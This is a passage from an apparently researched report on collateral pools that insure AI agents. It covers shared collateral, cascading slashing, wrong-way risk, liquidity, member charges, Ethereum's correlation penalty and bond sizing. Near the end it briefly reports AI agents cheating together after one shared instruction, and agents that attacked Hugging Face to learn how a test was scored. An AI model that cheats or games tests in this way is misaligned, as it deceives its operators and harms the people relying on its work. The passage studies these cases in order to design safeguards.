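| 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 10 | 3.8 |

Reusing collateral therefore works as leverage. Like an investor who buys shares with borrowed money, the pool takes on more exposure than its capital could cover, which raises both the fees it earns and the losses it could suffer.

Pools can still reasonably reuse the same collateral if they are unlikely to need it at the same time. Suppose three pools like the one in the running example share a $61m fund. If their members use unrelated models, two shocks in the same year are very unlikely, and the 99.9% loss level for all three pools together is about $64m. The pools are then in effect one larger pool. If all three depend on the same model, the level is about $182m, and in a shock year the fund pays about 34 cents of each dollar owed. Each pool's accounts show $61m in both cases, so a manager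 who looks only at one pool's accounts can't tell them apart.

### Why pools may reuse too much

Zhang and colleagues simulated four pools that chose how much to pledge to twelve blockchain services. They gradually raised the reuse cap, which limits gross exposure per unit of capital, from 1 to 12. In the version with the strongest common factor, this multiplied the pools' total reward by 2.47 and their expected shortfall in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77. Even when slashings were nearly independent, the shortfall grew more than the reward (by a factor of 4.60 compared with 3.00), so low correlation doesn't make unlimited reuse safe.

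With the strongest common factor, the pools took on 3.96 units of exposure per unit of capital, far below the cap of 12, because the model assumes they are averse to variance. A manager who earned fees and bore none of the losses might have taken on more.

Competition also led the pools to take on too much exposure. Each service in the model pays a fixed total reward and divides it in proportion to what the pools have pledged, so a pool can earn more by taking some of its rivals' share. In a second simulation, with a total of four units of capital and a reuse cap of 2, four competing pools took on 7.8 units of exposure, while a planner maximizing their combined benefit would have chosen 6.4. Competition raised expected shortfall by about 26%. When one pool controlled all the capital, it chose the same exposure as the planner.

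These are synthetic tests of blockchain services, with slashing probabilities and penalties drawn from invented ranges. The arithmetic of gross exposure carries over to agents, because a dollar pledged to three pools can still be paid out only once. The competition result would carry over if agent pools competed for limited fees by promising more cover per dollar, which is plausible but untested. The assumption about the size of losses carries over only to pools that cap their payouts, because a blockchain service can't take more than the stake pledged to it, while the damage an agent causes has no such limit. The model also uses smoothly varying shared factors and fixed probabilities, so it leaves out all-or-nothing shocks and attackers who time their attacks.

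In one test, pools that ignored correlation ended up with up to 6.3% more variance than pools that knew the true correlations. But estimating correlations from only 250 observations could lead to worse choices than ignoring them, while 5,000 observations gave much better results. Few agent pools will have 250 comparable periods of data, so shock scenarios are a better basis for limits on reusing collateral.

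EigenLayer now restricts the reuse of stake by letting only one service slash any given unit. EigenCloud's *Unique Stake* gives the example of an operator with 100 ether who assigns 85 of them to several services, each of which can slash only its own portion. An agent pool could adopt the same rule, although a bad update could still trigger slashings at every service at once.

*Elastic Restaking Networks* (Bar-Zur and Eyal, 2025) analyzes a compromise that allows pledges to overlap partially. Suppose an operator with $100,000 pledges $60,000 to each of two pools. If the first pool takes its $60,000, the second pool's pledge shrinks to $40,000. Whoever manages the second pool has to know this in advance, because they can count on only $40,000 in a joint failure.

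### How one loss can lead to others

Reuse creates another problem when collateral is supposed to deter cheating. If an operator with $100,000 at stake is sure to be caught, it would lose money by cheating to gain $90,000. But if an unrelated fault has already destroyed half the stake, cheating becomes profitable. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) calculates how far this effect can spread.

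In their model, corrupting a service earns attackers a prize and requires a certain share of the stake behind that service. A group of validators attacks when the combined prizes exceed the stake it would lose. After an attack, the services that those validators backed have less stake protecting them, so a second group may find an attack profitable, and then a third.

A small loss of stake can make an attack profitable. Consider a network with one service and two validators, whose stakes are $1,000 and $999,000. Attacking the service would gain them $1m but requires all of the stake, which they would then lose, so they have no reason to attack. Then a software error destroys the $1,000 stake. The other validator can now gain $1m by giving up $999,000, so a loss of 0.1% of the stake has led to the loss of all of it.

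A buffer limits the damage. Suppose that every group able to attack a set of services has a stake of at least 1 + γ times the combined prize. If a share ψ of all stake then disappears, the total loss, including every later attack, is less than:

(1 + 1/γ)ψ

To prove the bound, let D be the stake lost at first, B the stake of everyone who attacks afterwards, and π their combined prize. The attacks are profitable only if π is greater than B. Before the first loss, the buffer ensured that (1 + γ)π was at most B + D. Therefore (1 + γ)B < B + D, which gives B < D/γ. The total stake lost, B + D, is then less than (1 + 1/γ)D.

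With a 10% buffer, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all stake can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1%. The guarantee is much weaker for the larger shocks an agent pool has to worry about. If a faulty update destroyed 60% of the stake, the same formula would cap the total loss at 660%, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100%. To rule out losing everything in that case, stakes would have to be at least two and a half times the prizes.

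The buffer must also hold across the whole network. Chitra and Pai (2024), in *How much should you pay for restaking security?*, point out that the collateral one service needs can depend on any number of other services. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that no check limited to a service's own surroundings can rule out every cascade, unless we exclude attacks in which some attackers add nothing to the profit.

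Checking every possible group would take too long in a large network, but a simpler test is sufficient. For each service, the test divides the prize by the share of stake an attack needs, then assigns the result to the operators in proportion to their stakes. Suppose an operator supplies 10% of the stake behind each of two services, each with a $200,000 prize and an attack threshold of half the stake. Each prize counts as $400,000, so the operator's portion is $40,000 per service, or $80,000 in total. With a 10% buffer, the operator needs a stake of at least $88,000. If every operator passes, the bound holds, provided the prize estimates are right.

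All of this concerns deliberate attacks, so it matters for designs such as AgentCity, where a stake is supposed to deter agents from cheating, and much less for a pool that only compensates victims of accidents.

### Collateral that falls with the claims

Collateral that nobody has pledged elsewhere may still lose value in the event that triggers the claims. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of wrong-way risk. General wrong-way risk arises when counterparties become more likely to default as the wider market worsens. Specific wrong-way risk comes from the transaction itself, as when a pool holds shares in the company whose model its members run.

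Suppose the pool in the running example keeps its whole $61.3m in assets that fall 50% when the shock happens. It then has about $30.7m to meet $60m of claims, so victims get 51 cents on the dollar. To have $61.3m left after the fall, it would need to start with:

61.3 / (1 − w × d)

Here w is the share of the pool in the exposed assets and d is the fraction of their value they lose. If those assets fall 50%, the pool needs $122.6m if it is held entirely in them, or $68.1m if a fifth is in them and the rest is in cash.

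A manager could easily underestimate how often the shock and the 50% fall coincide. If each has a 0.5% chance per year, treating them as independent implies that they coincide about once in 40,000 years. They actually coincide once in 200 years, because the shock causes the fall.

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage roughly shows how far a provider's shares can fall. CRN's *5 Latest Developments On The CrowdStrike Outage* reports that the shares fell nearly 34% in less than two weeks. On one of those days they were down about 12%, as investors reacted to news that Delta planned to seek compensation. The claims were pushing down the price, so a pool that held the shares would have lost money as it had to pay out. A 50% fall is harsher than this case but a reasonable stress test for a company that depends on one model.

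If a pool issues its own token and holds it as collateral, doubts about the pool reduce the value of its reserve. A token from a restaking service or an agent marketplace has the same weakness when the pool's members are that service's main customers.

Baxi suggests that agents could post "compute bonds" of GPU-hours (time on AI chips) or credits for running models. If a provider suspends a model after a fault, credits for that model may be worth little. GPU-hours at an unrelated cloud company are safer, but they would still have to be sold because victims want money.

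*Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that locking up stablecoins, digital tokens designed to stay at one dollar, can be costly because the owner could otherwise lend them out or trade with them. It costs operators less to pledge shares or credits they already plan to keep, so a pool that accepts everything at face value will tend to attract the weakest collateral.

### Turning the collateral into cash within a week

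A faulty update could cause hundreds of failures in a day, and automatic schemes settle claims quickly. Suppose the $60m of claims all fall due within one week, and the pool holds assets with a book value of $80m, comfortably above the $61m it needs. The falls in price and the speeds of sale below are assumptions:

| Asset | Book value | Value after the shock | Cash raised in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
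| Cash | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Short-term government debt | $15m | $15m | $15m |
| Provider shares | $20m | $10m | $10m |
| Tokens, selling $0.5m a day | $15m | $7.5m | $3.5m |
| Compute credits, no buyers | $10m | $5m | $0 |
| Total | $80m | $57.5m | $48.5m |

The pool can pay about 81% of the claims on time. Selling the tokens faster would lower their price further, and if other pools hold the same tokens, all the pools will be selling in the same week.

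In April 2026, the lending service Aave had a severe liquidity crisis unrelated to AI. Aave lends deposited digital assets to borrowers who pledge collateral, and it accepted rsETH, a token that represents restaked ether. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), an attacker forged a message between two blockchains, a single verifier approved it, and the attacker took 116,500 rsETH from the reserve that backed copies of the token on other blockchains. The attacker pledged 89,567 of the tokens on Aave and borrowed about $193m in ether against them.

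Other depositors rushed to withdraw their funds. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* found that the ether available for withdrawal fell from $689m to $1.5m in two hours. Depositors still had claims worth billions, but Aave had lent the ether out. Aave's price feed still listed rsETH at the normal rate, so the system never started selling the attacker's collateral.

Aave's backstop fund was also shrinking. By April 20, stakers holding 18,922 of its 23,507 units had begun the 20-day notice period for leaving. Aave's report recommended pausing the fund to keep the money in, but a pause would also have turned off automatic payouts. Aave's treasury held $181m, including $54m in its own token, whose price had fallen about 21% over two days.

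*When the Peg Breaks* (2026) reports that in May, Aave seized all 89,567 of the attacker's pledged tokens but recovered none of the debt, because the tokens went toward restoring the backing of rsETH. The deficit was $195.3m. The recovery plan put to a vote on Aave's forum spared the backstop's stakers from slashing, so it used none of the money they had pledged against such losses.

The lending service Morpho, which keeps each market's money separate, lost only about $1m. Glassnode credits the separation, but Morpho had also accepted less rsETH, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from each.

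An agent pool can avoid several of these problems by not lending out its reserve and by making members give notice before they withdraw collateral. The notice period has to be long enough for claims to surface, which could take months after a theft of login details. The rules should also let the manager stop withdrawals while still paying claims.

### Checks an examiner can run

**Claims per dollar of capital.** Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting capital, gross exposure and the ratio between them separately, since a long list of commitments can make a heavily reused pool look diversified. For an agent pool, the ratio of maximum payouts to capital isn't enough, because it is above 1 in any pool that saves its members money. The examiner should also calculate the claims from the worst shared event, counting every pool that can draw on the same assets:

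| | One pool with $61.3m | Three pools sharing $61.3m |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum payouts per dollar of capital | $1.63 | $4.89 |
| Claims per dollar if the shared model fails | $0.98 | $2.94 |

If the capital would lose half its value in that event, the figures in the second row double. The examiner has to ask members and custodians about other pledges, because the pool's own books won't list them. Tying a separate reserve to each promise, as Hua and colleagues do, makes this easier to check.

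Some of the closest existing rules on what can be pledged as collateral are those for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and pay if one side defaults. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties Standard 5* bars participants from posting their own shares or debt, or those of closely linked companies. An agent pool should extend the ban to the shares and debt of any provider that many members rely on, even though the provider isn't a member. *Article 7 Collateral*, a rule for important payment systems, limits non-cash collateral to low-risk assets that are free of other people's claims and have reliable, regularly published prices, which would exclude most compute credits.

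A haircut is the discount from an asset's market price when the pool counts it as collateral. The trade body ICMA explains in *Demystifying Repo Haircuts* (2025) that traders demand larger haircuts when the collateral and the party pledging it are likely to fail together. With a 15% haircut based on ordinary price swings, the pool would count $61.3m of provider shares as $52m, but a 50% fall in price would leave them worth less than $31m. The haircut should therefore be at least as large as the price fall expected in the shock, plus an extra discount for slow sales. The pool should also limit how much of any one asset it holds.

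The Reserve Bank of Australia also advises setting haircuts high enough in calm periods that they don't have to rise in a crisis. A pool that raised haircuts after a shock would demand more collateral from members already paying for their own agents' failures.

The examiner should find out who can move the pledged assets, how many people must approve a transfer and whether the custodian may lend the assets out. The payment system should have its own entry in the dependency register, because it may stop working on the day the members fail if it relies on the same model or software package. The surest test is a drill in which the manager sells a little of each asset and pays a test claim with those shared systems switched off.

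## Charging members for joint risk and deterring joint misconduct

The simplest way for a pool to collect collateral is to charge every member the same amount. This is fair in the running example, where all 1,000 agents are equally exposed to the shared flaw, but not when some members run different software and are therefore less exposed to it.

Suppose 900 members use the common model and 100 use unusual ones that fail independently, and every agent still has a 1% chance of failing in a year. The pool's expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% of years is about $56.2m, or $56,200 per member. If the 100 independent members formed their own pool, they would need only about $5,600 each by the same measure. With equal charges, they pay about ten times that and subsidize the members whose agents can fail together.

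*On a capital allocation principle coherent with the Solvency 2 standard formula* (2018) includes a fairness condition called "no undercut", under which no group of members should pay more inside the pool than it would need on its own. If a pool breaks this condition, the members who diversify it are the most likely to leave.

### Charging for the pool's worst years

A better rule charges each member its average loss in the years that are worst for the pool as a whole. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, gives the formula:

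charge for member i = E[Lᵢ | L ≥ q]

Lᵢ is the member's loss, L is the pool's total loss and q is the 99.9% loss level. In practice, the manager simulates many years, keeps the worst 0.1% and averages each member's losses in them. (If several simulated years tie at the cutoff, the manager counts a fraction of each.)

In the running example, the worst 0.1% of years are the 20% of shock years with the most failures. The top 20% of a bell curve averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so these years average 600 + 1.40 × 15.5 ≈ 622 failures. Each exposed member has a 62.2% chance of failing in such a year and owes about $62,000.

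Suppose the pool adds an agent that fails independently at the same 1% rate. Shocks don't affect it, so in the pool's worst years it still fails about 1% of the time and owes about $1,000 on average. (The figure is closer to $1,100, because the agent's own failure can make a year one of the worst.) An agent exposed to shocks generates the same average claims but needs about sixty times as much collateral.

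For the mixed pool, the charges are:

| | Equal charge | Charge for the worst years | Cost in a separate pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 900 members on the common model | $56,200 | $62,300 | $62,300 |
| Each of 100 independent members | $56,200 | $1,100 | $5,600 |

Neither group can now do better by leaving. All members should still pay the same $1,000 a year toward ordinary claims, since they cause such claims at the same rate. The charge for the worst years only determines how much collateral each member must lock up.

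The difference gives operators a modest incentive to choose an unusual model. If locking up money costs 5% a year, $61,000 less collateral saves about $3,000 a year. If the unusual model failed 4% of the time instead of 1%, the extra claims would use up the whole saving.

Tasche shows that these charges add up to the pool's expected shortfall and that no member pays more than its stand-alone requirement. If the pool holds a different total, such as the 99.9% loss level of $61.3m, the manager can scale every charge by the same factor. If the manager instead charged each member the amount by which the pool's requirement would fall if that member left, each charge in the running example would be about $61,100, and the pool would be $1.1m short of its expected shortfall.

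### When charges change as the pool grows

Estimates of individual charges are volatile, as Tasche notes. If the manager simulates a million years, the worst group contains 1,000 of them. An independent agent fails in only about ten of those 1,000, so its estimated charge could easily be off by a third. The manager can reduce this error by averaging across members with the same entries in the dependency register.

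A larger problem is that charges can jump when membership changes. Suppose the 100 unusual agents share a second model, which has an independent 0.5% shock. While 900 members use the first model, a failure of the second usually causes losses too small to put that year among the pool's worst, and its users owe about $2,200 each. Then 1,000 more members who use the second model join. The worst years are now those in which the second model fails, so the charge for the original 100 rises to about $62,000. The charge for users of the first model falls from about $62,000 to $2,200, although their agents haven't changed.

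Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, study how to prevent newcomers from making existing members worse off. They prove that when members are averse to risk in a standard sense, there is always a division that no subgroup would want to leave. Protecting existing members every time someone joins is harder, and several well-known rules do not always do so. The paper gives conditions under which two rules work. One divides the savings from pooling in proportion to the risk each member brings, and the other uses the prices that a market for the members' risks would produce. A pool can write either rule into its founding terms without knowing who will join later, but it would have to check that the conditions hold for its own losses.

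For an agent pool, a simpler protection is to calculate charges at several cutoffs, average them and scale the result to the required total. When charges are based on the worst 1% of years, they include both models' shocks, and every member in the enlarged pool owes about $30,000. Averaging this with the charges for the worst 0.1% would make the jump smaller, but it would also weaken the incentive to avoid the largest concentration. The manager could also fix each member's charge for a year at a time.

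*Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) describes an alternative in which members pool their individual losses but keep their original shares of any common shock. An agent with no exposure to a faulty model would pay nothing toward the damage from it. Unexposed members would therefore no longer subsidize exposed ones, but the members who share the model would still need enough money to pay when it fails.

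### Concentration surcharges and caps

The charge for the worst years is a weak warning that a pool is becoming more concentrated, because a member's charge rises little when others adopt the same model. Whether 300 or 900 of the 1,000 members use the common model, each user owes between about $62,000 and $64,000, although the total rises with the number of users.

A surcharge can still be justified because errors in the estimates matter more in a concentrated pool. If the shock disabled 80% of exposed agents instead of the expected 60%, the extra loss would be $6m with 300 exposed agents and $18m with 900. Attackers may also prefer to target widely used components. A pool could, for example, add 1% to the charge for each percentage point by which a component's share of total payouts exceeds 25%. At a 45% share, a $62,000 charge would become $74,400. Claims data could not establish whether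 1% is the right rate, so members should treat it as a policy choice.

A cap is blunter but doesn't require the manager to know how likely a shock is. If the pool limits its loss from any single event to $20m, and each agent can cost it $100,000, it can admit 200 agents that share a component. It could admit 333 if it relied on the estimate that only 60% would fail. The Basel Committee's 2006 rules, which Tasche quotes, are similar. They define a concentration by whether it could threaten the bank's health, and under them each bank should document how it calculates its limits.

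A cap on model providers alone would miss packages such as LiteLLM, so the cap should apply to every important component in the register. It should count maximum payouts rather than agents, since members may have different payout limits. Caps also make it harder to build a large pool. Three providers account for over 80% of agent deployments, so if 1,000 applicants had that mix, a cap of 200 agents per provider would exclude more than 200 of them.

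Members can breach a cap by switching models after they join. The pool can require notice of a switch and charge the new rate from the day of the switch. If a provider retires a model and many members have to move at once, the manager will probably need to allow a grace period, but the pool should collect more collateral or lower payouts during that period.

### How members might evade the charges

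Once independence saves a member $61,000 of collateral, members have a reason to exaggerate it. An operator could register an unusual model but send most requests to the common one, or buy an agent from a reseller that doesn't disclose which model it uses. It could also split its agents among several companies so that each appears to be a separate small member.

Machines can differ in real ways and still fail together. In the forum debate *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, a participant with experience running large online services explained that a big operator writes its configuration once and can then easily copy it to many machines. A mistake in the configuration reaches all of them, even if they are in different buildings. An operator of AI agents could likewise spread them across three clouds while giving them all the same faulty instructions.

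The same participant suggested reducing the penalty for validators that voluntarily declare a common operator, or raising it for those that don't. An agent pool could do this by treating undeclared components as shared, as the register already does for blanks, and giving a discount for declarations that the manager can check. Invoices from model providers and request logs are useful evidence because, to support a false declaration, an operator would have to falsify records that other companies also hold.

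If an incident reveals an undeclared component, the pool should still pay the victim, who had no part in the deception. It can then recover the unpaid charges from the operator. But it must be able to recover more than the operator saved, or hiding the component would cost the operator nothing on average.

### Ethereum's correlation penalty

Ethereum already makes the penalty for a fault depend on how many other validators commit one at about the same time. It slashes validators that contradict themselves, for example by signing two different blocks for the same place in the ledger. eth2book's *Slashing* explains that one such contradiction poses little threat, but many at once may be an attempt to rewrite the ledger.

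Under the current specification from Ethereum, a slashing proceeds as follows.

1. Ethereum immediately takes 1/4,096 of the validator's stake and begins removing it from duty.
2. It keeps the rest of the stake locked for at least 8,192 epochs (periods of 6.4 minutes), or about 36 days.
3. Halfway through, it adds up all the stake slashed in a 36-day window, from 18 days before the validator's slashing to 18 days after.
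4. It multiplies that sum by three, divides by the total stake on the network and takes the resulting share of the validator's stake, up to 100%.

As a formula:

correlation penalty = min(B, 3SB/T)

B is the validator's stake, S is the stake slashed in the window and T is the total stake.

| Share of all stake slashed in the window | Correlation penalty, as a share of each slashed validator's stake |
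|---|---|
| One validator with 32 ether | about 0.0002% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% |
| One third or more | 100% |

A lone validator with 32 ether therefore loses about 0.008 ether immediately and almost nothing in the correlation penalty. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* estimates that it loses about another 0.05 ether for the duties it misses while waiting to leave. The total is about 0.2% of its stake, but it would lose the entire stake if it committed the same fault along with a third of the network.

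In older descriptions, including eth2book's, the initial penalty is 1/32 and the correlation penalty rounds down to zero for small events. The Electra upgrade changed both. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, appears not to change the calculation, since Ethereum's draft doesn't mark that step as modified. Glamsterdam had no main network launch date when EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported on its test schedule in late November.

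The window runs in both directions so that the first validators to fail can't withdraw before the size of the event is clear. An agent pool would need a longer window, because victims may take months to discover a loss. The formula also doesn't depend on intent. According to eth2book, almost every slashing so far came from an operator running the same validator on two machines, perhaps in a misguided attempt to improve reliability. If a third of the network made that mistake together, Ethereum would impose the same penalty as for an attack.

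An agent pool couldn't use this formula to pay for its losses. If one of 1,000 members with equal stakes of $62,000 failed, it would lose $186 under the formula, while the victim might be owed $100,000. The penalty could only supplement the collateral that backs claims.

### Buterin's proposal for missed duties

In March 2024, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin opened the debate mentioned above by proposing a similar penalty for ordinary failures. Validators must vote regularly on the state of the ledger, and they pay a small penalty for each missed vote. Buterin suggested multiplying that penalty by the ratio of votes missed at that moment to the recent average, with the multiplier capped at four.

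The proposal assumes that validators with the same operator tend to fail together, so Buterin checked this against voting records. For brief lapses, same-operator pairs failed together 14.9 million times, compared with 8.4 million when he replaced each validator with a random one that had a similar failure rate. For longer outages, same-operator pairs failed together only about 7% more often than this baseline. The size of the excess depended heavily on the baseline, as it did with language models. A cruder baseline for brief lapses gave 0.9 million expected joint failures.

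The simulated penalties did little to help small operators. Buterin reported that their disadvantage relative to large ones shrank from about 1.4 times to about 1.3, but the printed results for that comparison are 1.42 and 1.40.

*EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), which Buterin coauthored, turned the idea into a formal proposal. A July 2026 reply in the original debate found that the drafted formula would change almost nothing, because it compared failures with a running count that would catch up with a 10% outage in about two minutes. The penalty would then return to normal. A validator caught in such an outage for a day would lose $6.17, the same as if it had failed alone.

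The revised proposal compares the offline stake with an average that moves halfway to a new level in about six days. If 10% of the stake goes offline, the main penalty starts at about 78 times its normal level, and a one-day outage costs each affected validator about 3.6 weeks of rewards. Validators that fail alone pay the same as now. dapplion and colleagues replayed four real outages. In one from December 2025, when nearly 30% of stake was offline at the peak, the original draft would have raised costs by 1%, while the revision would have multiplied them by 45.

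Ethereum's developers have not adopted the proposed penalty. In September 2026, Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) recommended leaving it out of Hegotá, the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam. Six graders gave it an average of 0.83 out of 4, and the stated reasons were added complexity and other priorities. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) now lists it as declined for that upgrade. The decision is weak evidence about whether the penalty would work, and nobody has tested it on operators who could change their setups in response.

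### Whether an agent pool should penalize joint failures

The argument in favor is that operators otherwise ignore some of the risk their choices create for others. An operator that picks the most popular model gets its convenience, while everyone in the pool bears the extra risk of a joint failure. A penalty that grows with the number of failures gives operators a financial reason to stay independent of one another, without requiring the pool to identify every shared component in advance.

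Members may object that they are paying for other people's faults. When a participant in the Ethereum debate made this complaint, someone replied in *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* that validators can protect themselves by choosing different software or a different cloud provider. That is less convincing for a law firm that bought an agent as a finished product and can't change the model inside. It also doesn't help bystanders. Under the revised Ethereum proposal, a validator that happened to be offline for six hours during someone else's 40% outage would lose about three weeks of rewards.

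Large operators may find it easier to avoid the penalty, even though the Ethereum proposals aim to help small ones. Another participant noted that professional staking companies can afford several clouds, several kinds of software and staff on call around the clock. Small operators also take longer to make repairs. The revised proposal partly accounts for this by charging most in the first hours. In the December 2025 replay, validators that took 24 to 36 hours to recover paid 1.5 times as much as those that took six to eight hours, compared with 4.7 times under the current rules.

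Members of an agent pool would face a large penalty for a joint failure when they are already repairing systems and losing customers, and when the pool may be asking them for more money. The penalty could bankrupt members that would otherwise have replenished their collateral.

Joint penalties can also encourage concealment. Ethereum can detect a missed vote without anyone's cooperation, but an agent pool often learns of a failure from the operator. Suppose an operator discovers that a faulty update has made its agent overpay invoices. If the operator reports this, the manager will look for the same fault elsewhere, and each case found will raise the operator's penalty. The operator therefore has a strong reason to delay a report that could stop the losses. The pool could weaken this incentive by waiving the extra penalty for the first members to report.

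Attackers might also exploit the penalty. A participant in the Ethereum debate argued that larger penalties for joint failures let an attacker do more damage by forcing one. dapplion and colleagues propose destroying the extra penalties, because sharing them among the remaining validators would reward anyone who knocked a competitor offline. An agent pool can instead pay the extra penalties to victims, but it shouldn't distribute them to the members that didn't fail.

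Charging in advance seems better for accidents. An operator sees the difference between a $62,000 charge and a $1,100 charge while it is still choosing a model, and reporting a failure doesn't change the charge. Extra penalties after the event make more sense for members that hid a shared component or deliberately broke the rules.

### Why copies of a model may misbehave together

Deliberate rule-breaking can also be a shared failure. Copies of a model that get similar instructions and the same chance to profit from cheating will tend to make the same choice, even without communicating. A capable copy might also infer that the others are deciding to cheat too and that investigators will soon have more cases than they can handle.

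In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence in the shared instructions led many agents to cheat before they could see one another's work. The agents had no money at stake, so the experiments don't show how they would respond to a bond. But the results suggest that a manager shouldn't treat 1,000 decisions by copies of a model about whether to cheat as independent. Similarity between copies can also help the pool, since copies of a model that reliably refuses to cheat will tend to refuse together.

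### How large a bond has to be

Suppose an operator can gain G by letting its agent cheat, the chance of detection is d, and a detected cheat costs the operator its whole bond, B. The expected profit from cheating is G − dB. Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, so the condition for deterrence is:

B ≥ G/d

With a gain G of $50,000 and a detection probability d of 50%, the bond B must be at least $100,000 to deter cheating. This assumes an operator caught cheating keeps the gain. If the operator also has to return it, the condition becomes B ≥ G(1 − d)/d, and a $50,000 bond is enough.

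If the rules confiscate only part of the bond, the bond must be larger. AgentCity requires a bond of 3.76 times the mission's value, based on a detection rate of 0.805 and a penalty of 33% of the bond: 1/(0.805 × 0.33) ≈ 3.76.

The chance of detection may fall when many agents cheat together, because someone has to examine the evidence. Suppose adjudicators can handle 100 cases before the evidence expires, and they prove half of the cases they examine:

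| Agents cheating at once | Chance of detection | Bond needed to deter a $50,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 50% | $100,000 |
| 200 | 25% | $200,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | $1m |

A $100,000 bond therefore deters an operator that expects to be the only one cheating. But if 1,000 agents cheat, each gains $50,000 and loses an average of $5,000 (5% × $100,000), for an expected profit of $45,000. So the bond deters operators as long as they expect it to deter the others. Copies of one model are especially likely to pass the threshold together.

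Requiring $1m from each of 1,000 members would lock up $1 billion, ten times the $100m in full bonds that the pool was meant to replace. Keeping the chance of detection from falling is usually cheaper. If operators must keep signed logs until every case is closed, and nobody can withdraw a bond before then, a backlog delays punishment without preventing it. Automatic checks, such as those in Verifiable Agent Insurance, can handle many more cases than human reviewers, at least for rules that a computer can test. The pool can also reduce the possible gain from misconduct by limiting how much money each agent controls.

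Pooling also weakens deterrence because members share the penalty for one member's misconduct. Under AgentCity's sharing rule, a member with 5% of the stake loses only $5,000 from a $100,000 slashing for its own misconduct. To deter a $50,000 gain at a 50% chance of detection, the member's own loss would have to be $100,000, which requires a total slashing of $2m. Each member should therefore have a separate bond that it loses first when its own agent breaks a rule, with the shared fund covering victims' remaining losses. Even the $62,000 from the running example, if all of it were at risk, would deter gains only up to $31,000 at a 50% chance of detection and $3,100 at 5%.

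### Accidents and hijacked agents

The deterrence condition applies only to someone who is choosing whether to cheat and would lose the bond. A larger bond doesn't deter accidents, because nobody chooses them. It also doesn't deter an attacker who has hijacked an agent, because the attacker keeps the gain while the operator loses the money. It may not deter a misaligned model either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a test was scored, and a bond posted by their operator would have deterred them only if they were also trying to protect the operator's money.

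A bond can still lead the operator to take more care. If $62,000 is at risk and better monitoring would cut the yearly chance of losing it from 1% to 0.5%, the monitoring is worth up to $310 a year to the operator. With $1m at risk, it is worth up to $5,000. These figures assume that the operator can find a precaution that works, which may be hard when the fault is in a model that another company trained.

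## Testing whether mixing models or vendors restores pooling

The running example needs about $61m because one faulty model can hit all 1,000 agents. One remedy is to spread the members over several vendors, so that a fault at one leaves the others' customers unharmed. This can work very well, but only if the vendors' models rarely fail together.

### Four vendors instead of one

Suppose four vendors each supply 250 of the agents. Each vendor has an independent 0.5% yearly chance of a shock, and a shock still makes 60% of the exposed agents fail. Each agent's total risk stays at 1%, and the pool's expected loss at $1m.

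A shock at one vendor now causes about 250 × 0.6 = 150 failures, and the other 750 agents add about five at the background rate, for an average total of 155 with a standard deviation of about 8. The chance that at least one vendor has a shock in a given year is 1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 2%. Shared failures therefore happen about once in 50 years instead of once in 200, but each is a quarter of the size.

Two vendors have shocks in the same year with a probability of about 0.015%, which accounts for 0.015 of the 0.1 percentage points beyond the 99.9% level. The other 0.085 points must come from years with exactly one shock, which make up 1.97% of all years. The 99.9% level is therefore the number of failures exceeded in 0.085/1.97 ≈ 4.3% of one-shock years. That number is 1.71 standard deviations above the mean for those years, so the level is 155 + 1.71 × 8.1 ≈ 169 failures, or about $17m.

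Mixing vendors has cut the collateral by more than 70%. With two equal vendors, the collateral would be about $32m, and with ten, about $12m. Unequal shares weaken the effect. If one vendor supplied 550 agents and three others supplied 150 each, the collateral would be about $34m, because the largest vendor's shock would determine the amount.

Now suppose that 0.2 percentage points of each vendor's 0.5% annual shock probability come from a cause that affects all four vendors at once, such as an attack that works on every model. The other 0.3 points remain specific to that vendor. Each vendor is as reliable as before, but a shock to all four now has a probability of 0.2% a year and causes about 600 failures. Half of the years with such a shock have more than 600 failures, so the annual probability of more than 600 is 0.1%, and the 99.9% level is back at about $60m.

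| Arrangement | Average ρ between members | 99.9% loss level | Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0.18 | $61m | $62m |
| Four vendors, no common cause | 0.04 | $17m | $19m |
| Four vendors, 0.05 points from a common cause | 0.06 | $17m | $40m |
| Four vendors, 0.2 points from a common cause | 0.10 | $60m | $61m |

In the last row, the average correlation falls by almost half, while the collateral falls by about 2%. In the third row, the common cause occurs in fewer than one year in 1,000, so only the expected shortfall reflects it.

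The number of vendors therefore matters much less than the probability that a single cause produces failures across vendors. Nobody has measured that probability for AI agents, but several kinds of evidence suggest it isn't zero.

### Models that trade alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether different companies' models trade alike. Seven models each responded to 64 invented market situations that differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged five responses per situation. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, since buying an underpriced asset is correct, and measured how closely each pair of models matched in their remaining behavior.

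Ross and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of the seven models. The more capable the two models were on average, the more closely their remaining behavior matched, and this held for both capability scores used. Whether the two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Kim and colleagues similarly found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even across companies.

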